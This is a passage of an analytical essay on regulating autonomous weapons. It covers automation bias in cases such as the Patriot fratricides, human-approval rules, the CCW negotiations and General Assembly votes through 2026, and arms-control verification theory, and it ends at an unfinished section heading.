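The December 2025 draft also included a request for states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why. In March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

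On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's original directive, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was tracking a missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. People had approved the attack on the Tornado and were supervising the system that attacked the F/A-18, but their involvement did not save either aircrew.

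The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and that the system ran largely automatically. It also noted that there were few real targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. An operator who had seen it perform almost perfectly in training, against mostly hostile targets, would not expect so many false alarms.

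Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias more systematically in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. The researchers varied how well they said the adviser performed.

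People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected the answers. The bias among people with a little knowledge should worry armies that plan to give thousands of conscripts a short course on AI-guided drones. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so their results cannot show what a given course would do. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

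*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill. In two experiments, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of the images from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot also gave a recommendation, which was random. When it contradicted the participants' answer, they reversed that answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

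Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, and who defers to a decision aid in six out of ten disagreements regardless of who is right, ends up right in 46 per cent of those disagreements, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Real decision aids are much more accurate than random advice, so accepting their advice will often be sensible. The experiment is better evidence that people have trouble recognising bad advice than that they should ignore all advice.

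Human control is harder to maintain when operators must review many targets. Israel's Lavender software reportedly generated tens of thousands of human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. The Lieber Institute describes operators who spent barely 20 seconds on each, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts. If they are right, one person could approve 10,000 targets in 56 hours, about a thousand of them wrongly. Human approval at this speed provides someone to hold responsible, but it cannot catch many errors.

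Limits set in advance do not require anyone to stay alert for them to work, an advantage their critics tend to overlook. An officer can choose an area and a time limit in an office, with a lawyer and a map. But the officer may still be relying on bad intelligence, or on software that suggested the area.

### What a required pause would do between rivals

A rule might require a human to spend, say, a minute reviewing any attack before a weapon fires. The case of the Tornado suggests that such a pause can prevent an unplanned clash, but only if better information arrives and somebody acts on it. Suppose a minute would bring contrary evidence in three quarters of false alarms, and operators would overrule the machine in a third of those cases. The pause would then prevent a quarter of the mistaken attacks. If training doubled the share of those cases in which operators overruled the machine,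 the pause would prevent half. Without that training, a longer pause would prevent at most a third, even if contrary evidence always arrived.

A one-minute pause can stop the first shot, but it is too short for a president to consult anybody. Once shooting has begun, the pause gives leaders little extra time to understand what is happening.

A rule requiring human approval may also put defenders at a disadvantage. A ship that detects an anti-ship missile 27 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, has 30 seconds to defend itself, and even a ten-second pause for approval uses up a third of that time. A government planning a surprise attack can approve its targets days ahead, so the rule would slow the victim's response but not the attack.

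Slower defences could make both sides readier to strike first, even if both kept the rule. If slower defences raised the loss from being attacked from 100 to 120 in the earlier example, the threshold for striking first would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

An exemption for defences against incoming missiles would avoid most of this, and the pause could still apply to attacks on crewed ships, aircraft and targets on land. But the exemption would cover the Patriot, which killed three airmen by mistake. States could narrow the exemption by allowing automatic fire only against objects close to the ship or base and heading towards it. The best version of a pause rule would therefore still depend on limits on area and target type set in advance.

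A pause is as hard for a rival to observe as any other software setting. If an armed boat takes a minute to react, an observer cannot tell whether a person was making a decision or the software had a built-in delay. Schelling argued that a state can benefit from giving up some capacity for surprise attack, but this applies only when the rival can see that it has done so. A hidden pause can make a state less likely to start a war by mistake, so the state has a reason to keep it even without inspection. It does much less to reassure a rival that fears a deliberate attack.

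Jamming is the greatest challenge to these rules. If a weapon cannot fire without approval, an enemy can disable it by cutting its radio link, and armies respond by letting software complete the attack, as they have in Ukraine. A strict approval rule therefore puts the side that obeys it at a disadvantage whenever the other side jams well. Ireland's proposal in September would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Norway took this to mean that people must be able to apply a new judgement whenever the law requires one, not that they must have constant control. Heavy jamming may prevent them from doing so with a single drone.

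Supporters of rules can answer that limits set in advance still apply when the link is lost, because they are stored on the weapon. This argument is stronger for limits on time and number of attacks, which keep working under jamming, than for geographic limits, which depend on navigation. Armies that jam radio links usually jam satellite navigation too, so a drone may cross a boundary without detecting it. The December 2025 draft allowed for lost links by accepting self-destruction or self-deactivation as alternatives to a human switching the weapon off.

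A limit on the number of attacks is among the hardest limits for an enemy to disrupt, but the group dropped it in September over the objections of Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC. It would matter for a boat with eight missiles, or for an officer who can launch fifty drones on one authorisation, though it would make little difference to a drone that explodes on its first target. A time limit is useful in all these cases. With a two-hour limit, even drones that had lost their radio links would stop attacking within two hours of a ceasefire.

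## Treaty limits: what is proposed and which states oppose it

A two-hour limit on a drone restrains an army only once its government accepts the limit, and premise 3 is that the governments that matter would accept it. Most states say they want a treaty with rules of this kind, but the United States and Russia do not, and in November 2026 they blocked the CCW from starting to negotiate one.

### What the two tiers would contain

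The ICRC's 2021 version of the two-tier approach remains the most specific. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A clear example would be a munition that kept learning after launch and so changed what it treated as a target. The proposal would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

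The ICRC defends its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people mainly on ethical grounds, but there is also a practical argument for it. A soldier can surrender or collapse wounded within seconds, which makes it unlawful to attack them, and a sensor that recognises human shapes may miss the change. This problem arises less often with tanks, because their crews rarely surrender.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with restrictions. The ICRC would limit their targets and the area, duration and scale of their use, keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require that people be able to supervise them and switch them off. These rules would clearly allow a Phalanx on a warship in the open ocean, but not a Harpy circling over a city, even if it attacked only radars.

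Other governments have used the same two-tier structure for a much weaker proposal. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles to the GGE that would prohibit what existing law already forbids, such as weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and would list measures to help armed forces obey that law. Unlike the ICRC's proposal, the articles would not ban an accurate autonomous gun that fires only at enemy soldiers on a battlefield with no civilians. A government can therefore endorse "the two-tier approach" without being willing to give up a weapon. The text that the GGE adopted in September 2026 leaves out the ban on targeting people.

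### From informal talks to a draft text

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held its first session in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. A push to open treaty negotiations failed at the December 2021 Review Conference.

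Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law in October 2023, and Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots. A month later the CCW parties mandated the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it over successive sessions. By March 2026 the chair had told Reuters that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's deadline, ThePrint reported.

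Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text nevertheless grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis. A year later the total had reached 76, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. These figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The organisation also counts 130 states that have at some point backed a binding instrument in general. The campaign's lower figure of 98 comes from the middle of the November conference.

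None of these numbers shows how many states support the text the GGE adopted. The 76 had endorsed versions from before the September deletions. The totals also show little about the positions of the most engaged states. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most in the March 2026 session, with Russia first and the United States fourth. Thirteen of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

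### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In October 2026 the seven states led by Austria and Brazil proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee at the Review Conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Magnus Løvold wrote the closest account of the conference, but he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his descriptions of motive need some caution.

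On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting an agenda because of a dispute over observers' speaking rights. Russia wanted to confine observer organisations to a single slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any party complained that an observer was being political. It was targeting the European Union, which has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to it, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). On 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference.

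Similar disputes had occurred before. A year earlier, the Eastern European Group had given up its right to nominate the conference's president. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* described the apparent shortage of candidates as unsurprising, given how often states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate.

Once the substantive talks started, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The table traces the wording from that point, based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

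| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements |
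| Saturday, about 2.00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The GGE will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework (JURIST).

In its last objections, Russia rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the two o'clock text did not commit anyone to a treaty and its consensus requirement would have let Russia block any outcome of the talks. A government whose only complaint was that existing law is adequate would have risked very little by agreeing, so Russia may have had other reasons to refuse. But its delegation may simply have lacked the authority to agree. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow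 that would allow negotiations of any kind.

### Whether the new mandate is progress

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, while Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

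The defenders' argument about the wording has some merit. The GGE's 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself. "Elaborate" is also an accepted term in treaty-making. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The CCW has also produced binding law from an open-ended mandate. In December 2002 its parties told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without settling whether it would be legally binding, and a year later they adopted it as Protocol V.

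The CCW's most recent protocol dealt mainly with clearing unexploded shells after a war, and it didn't require any army to give up a weapon it expected to need. Under the November mandate, the United States and Russia have the same reasons to refuse as before and the same power to do so. Both countries will also have had two more years to buy autonomous weapons and train soldiers to rely on them, which usually makes a weapon harder to ban.

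### The votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, give a better picture of opinion than the CCW's consensus documents. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, approved a resolution urging CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. Løvold reported that the vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

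The resolution probably attracted 163 votes partly because it asked for "an instrument" without saying it should be binding. The campaign could find only 98 states that supported or were open to a binding one. The opponents matter more for Premise 3, which is about the states whose weapons could start or widen a great-power war. They included the United States, Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons; Israel, which is widely believed to have them; and Belarus, which has said that it hosts Russian ones. Several of the states that Premise 3 is about were therefore unwilling to endorse even a resolution that did not call for a binding instrument.

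Their positions have changed, though. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia cast the five votes against the first resolution in 2023, according to a United Nations summary. Computer Weekly listed China and Israel among the abstainers, while the United States voted in favour. The 2024 resolution passed by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and set up talks in New York open to every UN member, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined the opponents, and India was no longer among them. Only Russia and Belarus voted no in both 2023 and 2026.

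Much of this is due to a change of US administration, which suggests that US opposition is less settled than a decade of diplomacy in Geneva makes it appear. It also means that a rival could not count on US agreement lasting beyond the next election unless a treaty made it hard to reverse.

### Objections based on law

The most common official reason for opposing new rules is that the existing ones are enough. Russia said so again in November. The British government similarly described humanitarian law as a robust framework that already regulates the development and use of weapons in its 2024 reply to a House of Lords committee. Israel has long argued in the CCW that this law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no additions.

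States had a general rule against causing unnecessary suffering long before they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The specific ban was still useful because officers can know in advance what a detailed rule forbids, whereas much of the argument over a general principle comes after the attack. It is also odd to oppose a treaty because it repeats existing law, since a state that already obeys the law would lose nothing by signing. The opponents' best answer is that a clause can turn out stricter than the principle behind it. If a treaty banned weapons whose effects users "cannot anticipate", prosecutors and other governments might apply that phrase to any attack that went wrong.

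China will not support a treaty until definitions and scope are settled. In April 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Such a ban could protect civilians if armies respected it, but it would do little to reassure rivals, because each side could still build and test the weapons and would then only have to decide to use them.

India has defended the CCW as the proper forum and considers a binding instrument premature. Early in the talks, Indian diplomats warned that controls must not widen the technology gap between states, a familiar grievance for a country that remained outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They also said that states might use force more readily if they expected fewer casualties of their own. India therefore accepted part of premise 1, much as Altmann and Sauer later argued it, but opposed the treaty that others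 wanted to base on it.

### Objections based on military need and sovereignty

In another working paper from 2018, the United States listed ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, including more accurate attacks and munitions that disarm themselves if they miss. Israel also argues that autonomy can make attacks more precise. This is a fair argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but few governments propose that, and the argument is weak against a ban on unpredictable ones.

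The second Trump administration also objects on principle. In November 2025 it opposed a separate resolution on military AI that the United States had supported a year earlier. In its explanation of vote, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the administration said the resolution could lead to a regime of "centralised control" over a critical technology and over American forces, and that any UN effort to settle how AI develops would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The resolution led to a three-day informal meeting. If officials objected to that, changing the wording of a weapons protocol would probably not satisfy them.

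Russia wants defence interests weighed against humanitarian ones. A rule that required a working radio link would put both Russia and Ukraine at a disadvantage while they are jamming each other's drones.

Ukraine's official position, that a human must make any decision to strike, would fit many versions of a treaty. But Ukraine is smaller than Russia and relies on software to finish attacks under jamming, so it would take a great risk by accepting limits that Russia rejects. Several European states have already withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines, which they had followed for years, because of the threat from Russia.

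### Objections based on distrust

A state may sincerely prefer that everyone follow the rules, yet fear, as American diplomats do, that its adversaries would ignore them. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 5, arming while its rival holds back at 3, both sides arming at 0, and holding back while its rival secretly arms at -20. It prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but should accept a ban only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that the rival will comply. If it could keep enough defences to cut the loss from 20 to 5, it would need to be only 71 per cent sure.

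This makes distrust the easiest of the three objections to address, at least in theory. Inspections could make a government more confident that its rivals are complying, and exemptions for defensive weapons could reduce what it stands to lose. Better drafting might meet some of the legal objections. Military need is harder to address, because a state that expects to do better with a weapon than without it will refuse a treaty even if its rival is certain to obey it.

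Governments rarely say which objection is decisive, and legal arguments are more acceptable in Geneva than an admission that the army wants the weapon. If distrust were the main obstacle for the United States and Russia, they would probably ask for strong verification, as Washington often did in nuclear negotiations. In the CCW, they have instead asked for voluntary guidelines, which nobody verifies. This suggests that the main obstacle is military need or a belief that verification would be hopeless.

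### Leaving the CCW

If each of the 128 parties to the CCW independently had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, there would still be about a 72 per cent chance that at least one would object. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the convention, modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

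Article 8 of the CCW offers a halfway option. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is at least 65 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text. But the article also requires states to adopt any new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which a UN conference adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore skip the vote on convening the conference and still claim a veto when the protocol came up for adoption.

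Supporters could instead negotiate under the General Assembly or in a conference of their own. The precedents are mixed. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. The Assembly adopted it by vote within days, and China joined in 2020. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

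Supporters of going ahead without the major powers argue that a smaller group of states can write a stronger treaty sooner. The treaty could include the ban on targeting people, which has no prospect of consensus in Geneva. Parties might stop making or selling components for banned weapons, and US allies that joined would have to ask what weapons American forces planned to use in joint operations. Governments that refuse to sign a treaty sometimes adapt to its norms anyway. Stop Killer Robots holds that getting a binding instrument matters more than which forum produces it.

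This argument is persuasive for protecting civilians, since each army that accepts the rules is one fewer that might break them. But strategic stability depends on pairs of rivals, and a treaty among willing states would often bind only one state in a pair, or neither. Neither the United States nor Russia would join. Austria and New Zealand, which lead the campaign, are not close to war with any country. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 and told the November conference that the conference's decision would determine the CCW's credibility, but it would be unlikely to bind itself while India stayed out.

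A separate treaty could still help stability indirectly if its norm eventually spread to the major powers. It might also give them an excuse to stop attending the GGE, one of the few places where American, Russian and Chinese officials argue over the same text about these weapons. That is a reason to keep the GGE going while other states negotiate elsewhere, which the GGE's new mandate does not prevent.

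### Which of the proposed rules concern stability

If the major powers accepted a two-tier treaty, its effect on a crisis would depend on which rules it contained. Most of the proposed rules come from humanitarian law.

| Proposed rule | What it would do for civilians | What it would do in a crisis between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Prevent some attacks that nobody foresaw | Prevent some accidents that look deliberate |
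| Ban on targeting people | Spare civilians mistaken for soldiers | Help mainly on guarded land borders |
| Only objects that are military by nature as targets | Protect homes, buses and power stations | Little, since warning radars remain legal targets |
| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Reduce exposure to a faulty weapon | Keep an accident small |
| Ability to switch a weapon off | Let an operator stop a mistaken attack | Let leaders halt a clash, if the link works |

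The proposed ban on targeting people usually gets too little credit for reducing the risk of escalation. If an autonomous sentry gun shot a soldier on the border between the two Koreas or along the line dividing Kashmir, it would cause the kind of casualty that led Lin-Greenberg's wargame players to recommend air strikes. The ban would change very little at sea, where the United States and China are most likely to clash.

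The provisions deleted in September included several that would have been most useful for stability in a crisis, such as the limit on the number of attacks and the requirement for traceable operation. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, reportedly led the push for the deletions, even though the document was not binding.

Other useful rules were never proposed. The GGE's text does not bar autonomous weapons from attacking early-warning radars, command centres or missile submarines, require armed drones to keep a certain distance from a rival's ships, or oblige a government to explain an accidental attack. The General Assembly has expressed concern in its resolutions about arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. But the CCW, as its full title states, exists to restrict weapons that are "excessively injurious" or indiscriminate, and a precise strike on an empty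 radar station does not fit either description.

The number of signatures matters less for such rules. A ban on autonomous attacks against missile submarines would need agreement only from the few navies able to hunt them, and a separation distance in the South China Sea could begin with two governments. That removes the problem of 128 vetoes, but the United States, Russia and China would still have to agree, and at a week of talks in Geneva that just ended, the United States and Russia opposed using the word "negotiate".

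## Compliance: earlier weapons treaties and the problem of verification

If the United States, Russia and China agreed to keep autonomous weapons away from each other's missile submarines, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Premise 4 is that states can check this or have their own reasons to comply. Checking is difficult because an inspector who confirms that a naval base holds no forbidden drones also sees how the base defends itself.

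The American political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem explains much of why states so seldom limit their weapons. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it, and they ask why states so often refuse.

### What inspections reveal besides cheating

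Their model has two states. State B can arm, and State A tries to watch it. They meet over many rounds, each of which has four steps:

1. A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step of its own, such as an arms build-up or an attack.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs money and succeeds only some of the time.
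4. A may detect the investment before the next round, and inspectors improve its chances.

Without an agreement, state B arms because a stronger B can demand a bigger share. State A foresees this and may build up its own forces or attack, which leaves both worse off. An agreement avoids those losses, and A can use part of what it saves to reward B for holding back. The reward deters cheating only if B is likely enough to lose it by cheating, so A's chance of detecting a violation has to reach some minimum. That minimum is higher when the weapon is more valuable or B could get it faster.

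Satellites and spies are sometimes enough for state A to verify that state B is complying with an agreement. When they are not, B has to allow inspections, but it will refuse any that would reveal so much about its weaknesses that A would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the agreement.

A hypothetical example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose B gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 10 if A catches it. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 75 per cent. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 80 per cent of cheating would make an attack on B attractive. An agreement is then possible only if inspections catch between 75 and 80 per cent of cheating. If a better weapon raises the gain from cheating to 50, A needs about an 83 per cent chance of detection. That is above the 80 per cent limit that keeps B safe, so no inspection would work for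 both sides.

The model implies that the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, if inspections exposed nothing except cheating. But Coe and Vaynman assume that B can make only modest progress in a single round, so A has time to react. This assumption fits autonomous weapons badly, because an army that can make its drones autonomous with an overnight software update may finish arming before its rival notices.

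### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons. The same service protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

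Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. This is hard to establish because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. There is much stronger evidence, including recordings of Saddam's meetings, for the narrower point that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspections.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. That discovery might have led France to doubt Britain's promise of protection against Germany.

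The most useful precedent for autonomous weapons is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed a sensor at one missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Such a sensor works because the banned missile differs physically from the others, so it could not distinguish between two drones that differ only in their software.

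Politics also helped, as Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing objections after concluding that the military's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues more broadly that the uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

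### Why drones are harder to check than battleships

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the theory by asking why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely if the versions look alike, and a close look reveals a great deal about other weapons and products if the technology is widely used.

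Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments have accepted inspections. Warships have only the second problem. Navies and shipping companies use vessels for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, so rivals can monitor warships from outside.

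Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems the "dead zone". In their study of 24 weapons technologies, five fall into it for at least part of their history: biological weapons since 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and drones since 2006. States reached a treaty only on biological weapons, and it has no verification system. Drones were easier to control when they had few civilian uses. Then commercial competition made small ones cheap, and many military drones now look like civilian models.

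Limits on autonomy are also hard to verify in a way that this framework does not fully capture, because a piloted military drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the software, which armies are especially reluctant to show a rival. A rival that saw the code for recognising air-defence radars could learn which signals the army can identify, and so how to disguise its own radars. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, detection and exposure rise almost together.

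The framework may be too pessimistic. No treaty limits motor vehicles, for example, but that may be because few governments have wanted one. Classifying a technology also takes judgement, which may be biased when researchers already know which weapons ended up with treaties. More importantly, states can sometimes leave the dead zone by limiting something easier to see. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and left states free to make them. Vaynman and Volpe cite it as an example of states coping with poor detection by narrowing an agreement.

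Vaynman's two papers give different reasons why the superpowers could agree on missile limits in 1972 after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the Soviet military moving its missiles into underground silos while space rockets stayed on surface launch pads, which let American analysts tell them apart. If satellites were decisive, states that want to limit autonomous weapons may have to wait for better sensors. If the separation of military from civilian rockets was decisive, governments could help by building autonomous and piloted weapons differently. But armies have good reason to build them alike, since a drone that works in either mode is more useful.

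### Four earlier limits on weapons

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. They find that limits tend to last when states do not value the weapon highly, the rule is simple, armies can obey it in practice, rivals can see whether they do, and few countries need to take part. Four of the cases they review bear closely on autonomous weapons.

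| Limit | Military value | Ease of checking | Who joined | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Very high against enemy trade | Easy, since ships went missing and survivors talked | The main naval powers | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest, since lasers that dazzle remain legal | Fairly easy after use, from eye injuries | 111 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Held, though few armies wanted the weapon |
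| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | High for defending a long border | Stocks are easy to hide, but laid mines leave evidence | 164 states by 2022, without the United States, Russia or China | Five European members left in 2025–2026 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High against airfields and spread-out troops | Fairly easy after use, from unexploded bomblets | 123 states by 2022, without the United States, Russia or China | No signatory had used them by 2022; Lithuania left in 2025 |

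The submarine rules required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before attacking and to provide for the safety of the ship's crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for survivors. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also radio warships for help, and within weeks Germany was allowing some attacks without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

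These rules failed because an enemy could make obeying them suicidal. Better verification would not have saved them, since everybody could already see the violations. A rule that a human must approve every attack has a similar weakness, because an enemy can jam the communications needed for approval. Limits stored on the weapon largely avoid this problem.

Armies gave up little when states banned blinding lasers, which limits the ban's value as a precedent for autonomous weapons. It looks like the best precedent because states adopted it before anyone had fielded the weapon, but armies kept lasers for other purposes, including temporarily dazzling an enemy. Scharre and Lamberth credit much of the ban's success to this narrow scope. An autonomous mode that lets a drone finish its mission despite jamming is worth far more to an army than a weapon that blinds soldiers.

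States tried to regulate landmines before banning some of them. A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted where armies could lay mines and required fences or warning signs around some minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and states have since removed over 53 million from their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth argue that complete bans generally work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. If so, the second tier of the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons may work less well than a ban, because it consists of rules about targets, places and times.

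The landmine ban came under pressure when Russia invaded Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that other countries might look at Ukraine and doubt the wisdom of giving up mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which the treaty bars from completing a withdrawal while it is at war, said it was suspending its participation.

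The five countries that left gave the required six months' notice. Verification can reassure a state that its neighbour is not cheating, but it cannot make a treaty worth keeping when the state's main enemy never joined. Even if inspectors had confirmed that all five were complying until the last day, they could not have kept them in. A notice period also gives less protection against autonomous weapons. A country that has destroyed its mines must buy or make new ones, whereas a country leaving a ban on autonomous targeting could have the software ready on the first day.

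The cluster munitions treaty shows that the definitions in a simple ban can contain important exceptions. Its members promise never to use cluster munitions, but the definition leaves out munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each of these weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and is designed to "detect and engage a single target object". Australia wanted to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. To protect civilians, states therefore made a form of autonomous targeting one of the conditions for keeping a weapon legal. States negotiating a later ban on autonomous weapons would have to decide how to treat these munitions.

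### What these cases can prove

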